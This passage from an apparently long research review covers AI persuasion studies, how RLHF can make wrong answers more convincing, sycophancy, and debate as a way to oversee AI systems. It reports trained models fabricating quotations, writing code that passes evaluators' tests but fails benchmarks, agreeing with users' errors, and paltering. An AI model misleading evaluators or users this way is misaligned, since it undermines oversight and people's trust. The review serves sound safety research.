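| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when later training was the same |
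| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 | Not given |

The reward model in the second row learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This method selects for persuasion much as RLHF selects for approval. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

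Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that increased persuasion most tended to make the models less accurate. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would raise persuasion to 15.9 points, and that the model would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, it made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to nearly seven.

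These falsehoods do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, its arguments became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. That total was a better predictor, explaining 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Plausibly, the falsehoods appear because a model prompted to supply more facts than it has gets some of them wrong.

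This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where telling the model to be accurate made it much less persuasive. The reason may be that most political issues have plenty of true facts on both sides, so an advocate rarely needs to invent any, while fewer true facts support a false conspiracy theory. If so, banning false statements handicaps an advocate only where the evidence is lopsided, which it may not be for a conceptual alignment claim.

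### Comparison with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with skilled people at changing opinions on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment with real money, AI increased charity donations by about three times as much as the fundraisers did.

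The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Second, the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' (roughly 55 words instead of 294) and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

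The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants felt they had learned less from the restricted AI and rated its arguments as weaker. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the 13 conditions in the first two studies, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the AI systems' advantage comes from how much information they supply.

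The evidence for this mechanism is good but indirect. The restriction reduced the number of claims the AI made, but it also made the AI slower and briefer, and no one randomly varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and it also predicted which human persuaders did well.

Volume can't be the whole explanation, because AI can persuade people when hardly any facts are available. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about it for *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). The public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. A chat with an AI still reduced belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about something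 else, while a list of the known facts reduced it by only about 1. The AI relied less on evidence, and more on urging caution while so little was known, than it did in chats about older theories.

Confident language may also explain AI's advantage. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, after analysing conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid human advisers. But in the comparison with expert debaters and other human persuaders, AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI systems' lead.

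Participants could barely tell when a persuader, AI or human, was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### How far this applies to careful review

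The people in these experiments differed in many ways from a researcher reviewing an argument about hidden goals. They had only a few minutes, heard one side, and got no reward for reaching the truth. Most gave opinions on policies, which have no right answer. The political experiments therefore show how AI systems change people's opinions and how accurate the systems' claims are, but not whether true conclusions persuade more than false ones.

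In the first experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with a reward for correct answers. The quiz included trivia, illusions and forecasting questions, all with two options. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with an adviser, either Claude or a person paid to persuade. For each question, the adviser steered them towards either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not help, and the rules banned web searches.

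People gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. For human advisers, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of about 2.4. So people followed Claude more often, but their agreement with it was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

Even the ratio of 1.9 may be due more to what people already knew than to true claims being more persuasive. A quiz taker who ignored the adviser and got 70% of the questions right would appear to follow correct advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time. That is a ratio of 2.3 without any persuasion.

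Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this problem by having the AI argue against each participant's first answer. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The main test was the last discussion, which covered a question the student had been very unsure about. Students switched to the AI's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so the fact that a student was persuaded is almost worthless as evidence that the AI was right.

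This looks very different from the logic puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick, where nobody who had solved it was talked out of the right answer. The students had an average confidence of only 21% in the answers they discussed last, so many of those who were right had probably guessed and had no proof of their own to compare with the AI's argument. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when people were already very confident in their position.

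The students' conversations lasted only 1.2 minutes on average, so they were hardly careful reviewers. But more time may not help much if a reviewer has no independent way to work out the answer. A researcher who has never settled whether training can produce hidden goals may be more like the students who were guessing than the people who had solved the puzzle.

When Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer after each discussion, the students learned to distrust an AI that was always wrong. It persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an AI that was always right. Without feedback, which reviewers of conceptual claims also lack, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people more often (48%) than the one that was always right (38%).

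How well careful reading protects people against a long list of claims depends on why long lists persuade. People may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, reviewers who weigh each claim should be less affected. Students who might have to take the proposed exam similarly paid more attention to the arguments than to the source. Alternatively, a long list may be more likely to include something the reader finds convincing. Careful reading would then offer less protection, because a careful reader would be more likely to reach that claim and think it through. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

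An opposing speaker could also make a difference. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an older model, Llama 3.1, won only 51.2% of its text debates against experienced human debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness and evidence.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is probably the greatest danger in careful review, because spending more time checking an argument's statements does not reveal what it leaves out. A reviewer could confirm every result that the argument about hidden goals cites and still not know about an experiment in which a similar training method produced a hidden goal.

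## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Most of the AI systems in these persuasion experiments were told to persuade. Training that rewards a model for outputs people approve of can have a similar effect without any such instruction, because people sometimes approve of answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. A simple theoretical model shows why wrong answers should then become more convincing, even when answers improve on average. The first experiment to test this with human evaluators found a large effect, but critics have since found problems in its training set-up that probably inflated the result.

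### Selecting for quality and appeal together

Suppose people's approval of an output, S, is the sum of its quality, Q, and its appeal, A. Quality is whatever the developers want to reward, such as the soundness of an argument. Appeal is everything else that raises their approval, such as a confident tone or a conclusion the rater already liked. A model writes many outputs, and the developers keep the one with the highest S. That output may have won because it was very good, very appealing, or fairly high on both.

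If quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, it is easy to work out how much of each the winner has. Let quality have a variance of 1 and appeal a variance of σ². The expected quality of an output with score S is then:

E[Q | S] = S / (1 + σ²)

Quality accounts for 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in scores, so on average it makes up the same fraction of any particular score.

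If σ = 2, appeal varies twice as much as quality, and scores have a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 5.6. About 1.1 of this (5.6/5) is quality, and the other 4.5 is appeal. If the developers had selected on quality directly, the winner's quality would have been about 2.5.

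The value σ = 2 is illustrative but plausible. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between approval and quality. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.49, between people's verdicts and whether the programs were correct.

In this example, selection improves the outputs but makes the bad ones harder to spot. Call an output bad if its quality is below average, and suppose a judge accepts any output with an above-average score. Before selection, half of all outputs are bad, and the judge accepts 65% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones. If only the highest-scoring output of every 100 is kept, about 11% of the kept outputs are bad. But kept outputs almost always have above-average scores, so the judge accepts nearly all of them, including the bad ones, and acceptance no longer helps to identify which are bad.

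The problem is worse if the model can't produce a good output at all. If all 100 candidates are equally wrong, selection depends only on appeal, and the winner is the most appealing wrong answer, which scores 5 points above the average candidate.

The results also change if quality and appeal are correlated. The table shows the average winner of 100 when σ = 2.

| Correlation between quality and appeal | Winner's score | From quality | From appeal |
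|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| −0.5 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| −0.7 | 3.7 | −0.7 | 4.4 |

A positive correlation is plausible where sound arguments are also clearer, and a negative one where the truth is unwelcome or honesty requires admitting doubt. If the correlation is below −1/σ (−0.5 here), picking the most approved output gives worse quality than picking one at random.

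The assumption of normal distributions also matters, because it means that selecting from more candidates raises quality and appeal in the same proportion. If a few outputs are extremely appealing but none are extremely good, the highest scores come almost entirely from appeal. The winner's quality can then fall towards the average as the number of candidates grows.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result that does not depend on normal distributions. When developers choose the output with the highest reward out of N, the share of outputs with a given feature changes by

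N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where g is 1 for outputs with the feature and 0 for the rest, and U is an output's reward rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the feature tend to rank higher. Raising U to a large power gives nearly all the weight to the top of the ranking, so a feature becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the most highly rewarded outputs.

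RLHF adjusts the model itself instead of picking from finished outputs, but Shapira and colleagues show that an idealised version of it works much the same way. This version multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Neither method can make a feature more common if every output already has it or none do.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Even if all 100 outputs were honest attempts at the question, the selection would still favour mistakes that happen to look right. The model also doesn't need to represent the rater's beliefs, because training makes outputs like the selected ones more likely, whatever the reason they were selected.

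When a reward model learns from many raters, their random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the errors they share do not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two sets of RLHF ratings systematically leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. These were judgments of harm, so they don't show how much shared errors distort judgments of correctness.

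### The first test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues trained two small open models, each with about seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and the task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. In a pilot study of the programming task, evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

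They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluation error, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
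|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. If about half the model's answers were right, an evaluator's approval was slight evidence that an answer was wrong.

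The evaluators do not seem to have become careless. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

Training made the wrong answers harder to catch. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also made subtler logical errors and argued for one answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes switched to the other partway through.

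Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also split its code into fewer functions and made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. Because its code was hard to read, evaluators relied more on their own tests.

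The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. This suggests that a tool for catching deliberate sabotage can miss errors that training has made convincing by accident, though the detector may simply not carry over from one kind of model to another.

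### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training software cut each passage off after 482 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. In a comparison of the full and shortened passages, GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

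In terms of the selection model, training had almost no differences in quality to select on, so it could select mainly on appeal. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original set-up, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell slightly. It chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other two changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not test which of those two changes prevented the fall.

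Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real raters often lack the time to check an answer against a long source. But their paper had not mentioned this and had described the training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

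The criticism is weaker for the programming task. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, and they would be surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

They also did not repeat any of the human evaluations. Their rerun shows that a model with enough information can become much more accurate under this kind of reward, but it doesn't show whether people found its wrong answers, the remaining 28%, more convincing than before. Quality and false acceptance rose together in the worked example, and the same could have happened in the corrected experiment. Finding out would require human evaluators.

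So the human results are good evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the reward has much access to the truth, but poor evidence about reading questions where both have the full text. Conceptual alignment claims may be closer to the case where access to the truth is limited.

*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper, reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results support the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together, but they don't measure whether readers came to believe anything false.

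### The appeal of a long explanation

Length can increase approval without improving accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In their second main experiment, they varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model said it was. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. Some responses gave only the model's stated confidence, with no explanation.

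People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical test moderately favoured there being no real difference between the two conditions.

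The probabilities the models assigned to their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's ratings did. On the same measure, those probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 59% or 60%. People's ratings became more discriminating when Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, with uncertain wording for low-confidence answers.

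However, answers that began by admitting doubt also received lower ratings. A model rewarded for how much people believe its answers would therefore gain by sounding sure and writing at length. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and the experiment involved no training, so it shows the incentive but not how strongly a model would respond to it. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a model trained on a reward learned from users' upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality.

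### The appeal of agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. A correct answer has to contradict a mistaken user, so it can appeal to them less than a wrong answer that agrees with them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one where participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI system. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. Personal conflicts seldom have a known right answer, so these ratings are not evidence that people prefer false statements to true ones. For factual questions, Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's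 beliefs, even after accounting for differences in truthfulness.

Reward models can learn this preference. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a cue such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

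They then had a model write several responses to each question and selected the one with the highest reward. Selecting from more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others. Human approval therefore does not always reward agreement, and selecting from more responses made the model's answers more truthful on most of these questions. But sorting questions this way requires already knowing which answers are right.

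It is less clear why raters prefer agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when users rate responses to their own questions. They have not tested this, but it may be relevant to Chandna and colleagues' distinction between paid annotators and ordinary users. Chandna and colleagues say that the known cases of deployed systems learning to mislead people came from optimising for users' feedback, and users typically rate answers to their own questions.

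Shapira and colleagues also worked out a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. They proved that the right penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, developers need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, including implied agreement.

### Rewards that check the answer

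Developers can reward correctness directly instead of correcting for each kind of appeal. Wen and colleagues tried this with the same two tasks, rewarding the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all of the benchmark's tests. Both models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the original rewards.

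Approval rose only slightly or fell. Training did not reward the question-answering model for explaining its answers well, and evaluators often said they were unsure about the answers. A developer relying on approval would have missed a real improvement.

Verifiable rewards like these avoid the problem only if the verifier checks what matters. The original reward for programs was also automatic, but it checked only two simple tests, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a set of tests or a proof checker rewards wrong outputs, the fault lies in the check, and developers can try to fix it. But when human ratings reward wrong outputs, the reward model may have learned exactly what the raters prefer.

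Checking the final answer also doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound, since a model can reach the right answer by a bad argument. For the claim about hidden goals, there is no known correct answer to check against. Software might verify a step written in formal logic, but a person would still have to decide whether the formal definition of a hidden goal matched what the researcher was worried about.

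## Do human judges get closer to the truth when AI systems debate?

Debate offers another way to check answers that software cannot verify. In most experiments, human judges have been more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The benefit was large when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not read, and smaller and less certain when there was no such text.

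### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after the opening answers would have forgotten the passport, and one who decided after the objection would not have known about the faster service. The debate therefore continues until one side expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind.

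The judge never hears most of the arguments relevant to the question. Each system picks the reply that it predicts will most weaken the other side's case, so a debate follows a single path through the possible arguments and counterarguments. If both sides argue well, the outcome is evidence about how the other paths would have ended. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves can still learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game.

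They also give a mathematical example. Suppose a system claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, but can test whether one number is prime. The system must also say how many primes there are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that these counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The system then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the two sides disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A system that gives a false total will lose to an opponent who knows the truth, but a system can't lose if its total and all its later answers are true.

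Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only do quick calculations could use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, if both sides played perfectly. This very large class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer the proof only as an analogy for debates judged by people.

Debate works only if the judge gets the last step right and the evidence the debaters reveal is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never shown. In their experiment, two systems took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

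### A debate about a hidden story

In the reading experiments by Michael and colleagues, quotations from the hidden science fiction stories served the same purpose. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. The judge saw a question about a story with two possible answers and gave a probability for each. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Statements were limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software highlighted to show the judge they were genuine. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions. The judge also updated the probabilities and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to continue it.

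In a made-up example that follows these rules, a judge must decide why a ship's engineer smashes the radio. Debater A says the engineer wants to stop the captain from reporting her for theft, and quotes a line where she tells him that nobody will hear him now. Debater B says she is hiding the ship from pirates, and quotes a passage where she notices the pirates changing course after every transmission. The judge's confidence in B rises from 50% to 70%, and the judge asks for evidence of the theft. A quotes a sentence where the engineer opens the cargo hold at night. B quotes the next sentence, where she takes out a spare part for the engine. The judge's confidence in B rises to 90%, and the judge ends the debate.

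Both of A's quotations were real, but the software could only confirm that the words were in the story. A judge who heard only A would have had to guess that the next sentence mattered. B had read the whole story and could supply what A left out, which is how an opponent like B defends against paltering.

The judges' scores rewarded them for giving honest probabilities:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The judge in the example scores about −0.2 if B is right and −3.4 if A is right. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped at once would score −1, so high confidence improves a judge's average score only if the judge is usually right.

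### Experiments with a hidden text

In the first experiments on these reading questions, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate with one turn per side, and then with two. Neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Elasky and colleagues cite these results as evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

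Michael and colleagues got a positive result the next year with longer debates, skilled debaters, and a story hidden from the judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers introduced consultancy months after the debates began, when the group of participants had changed somewhat. They checked their analysis with partial controls for this change.

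Judges also needed less of the story in debates. The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the text, while consultancies lasted 4 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can trust a debater's claim more than a consultant's, even without a supporting quotation, when the opposing debater had the chance to refute it and didn't.

The causes of wrong verdicts also differed between consultancy and debate. In 52% of the 25 or so consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. About as many debates ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A single verdict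 could have several causes. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and more training for judges to remove many of these errors, but they note that the dishonest debaters may also have missed winning strategies, which better ones would find.

Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 took the roles of debater and consultant. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. Its debates contained about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debates, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate. Its lies as a consultant were also easy to spot, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them.

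In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument. A second model then chose the version most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% without any help. Earlier readers with access to the stories scored 89% on a slightly less selective set of questions, so debate brought the judges most of the way to the accuracy they might have reached by reading.

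Judges' accuracy did not depend on whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Their confident verdicts were more often right. When Khan and colleagues left out verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts on finished transcripts remained, and 94% of these were right.

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard the models tried to persuade, this time with LLM judges. Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments can favour appeal over quality, and it did in consultancy. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. In debates, however, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Competition seems to have changed what was persuasive, and the stronger debaters did use more verified quotations. But all these models had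 been trained in ways that discourage lying, and they often conceded when defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work as well with models that are willing to deceive.

### What the quotations do

In another test with an LLM judge, Khan and colleagues compared debates that contained only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments, since debaters with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. The debaters' commentary therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, even though an opponent could challenge it.

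Without verified quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent another story in which that answer was right. The opponent could say it was invented, but the judge would have only one debater's word against the other's. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They expect useful debates in other fields to rely on something similar, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

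Quotations also make the judge's task much easier than answering the original question. The story is thousands of words long, but the judge may only have to read two neighbouring sentences and decide which answer they support. This resembles the prime-number debate, in which the judge tests a single number, but only loosely, because two honest readers may interpret the same sentence differently.

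### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

Most questions that people argue about have no hidden text, and people often have an opinion before the argument begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical ones. Of their 68 judges, half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. (The researchers also used claims about the climate, but only LLM judges assessed those.)

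Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. With a consultant, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

| Judges' prior views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points, not significant |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups of judges. Its lead over the consultant was much larger among mainstream judges because the consultant made them less accurate, which accounts for about half of the 15.2 points.

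Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Debate was not significantly better than consultancy at correcting judges who began with a wrong answer.

The consultancy results also show that persuading these judges was only weak evidence that the consultant was right. When the consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 74.7% of cases if the consultant was right and in 50.7% if the consultant was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

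Judges were overconfident in both conditions, but less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did barely better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancies (0.335).

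### Debates on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each debate was about a pair of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research into such flights and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words, and had no hidden text to quote from. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

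Individual judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Judges who talked to a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain of 16 points is more than twice as large as in the COVID-19 study. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gain could also have come from new guesses, because the group started below 50% and a judge who replaced a bad guess with a new one would be right half of the time without having learned anything.

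Other results from the same paper make it more likely that the debates themselves helped. In a group experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read debates, before any discussion. The increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. When Carro and colleagues pooled these participants with the individual judges, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, as were 74.0% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence.

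In another experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed should also do better on a question about an accident involving one. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the difference was not significant, and the confidence interval for the second figure ran from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, because final accuracy was about the same as for people who answered the question under debate. But the two groups' accuracy could have differed by as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the benefit transfers.

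### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of people who had read the same debate. When they counted the verdicts as votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident voters, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in any of their experiments with people. Both improvements were significant. However, these figures come from reanalysing the earlier judgments, and the percentages are consistent with only about 72 groups, which leaves an uncertainty of about 11 points either way.

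One would expect voting to improve accuracy modestly. If three judges each have a 61% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 66% of the time. The gain is smaller when a debate misleads the judges in the same way.

In the group experiment, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after people read the debate and 62.2% after they talked it over for three to ten minutes. This is probably because the right answer was harder to demonstrate than in the selection task. Everyone in a group had read the same debate, so those who had picked the right statement had nothing further to show the others.

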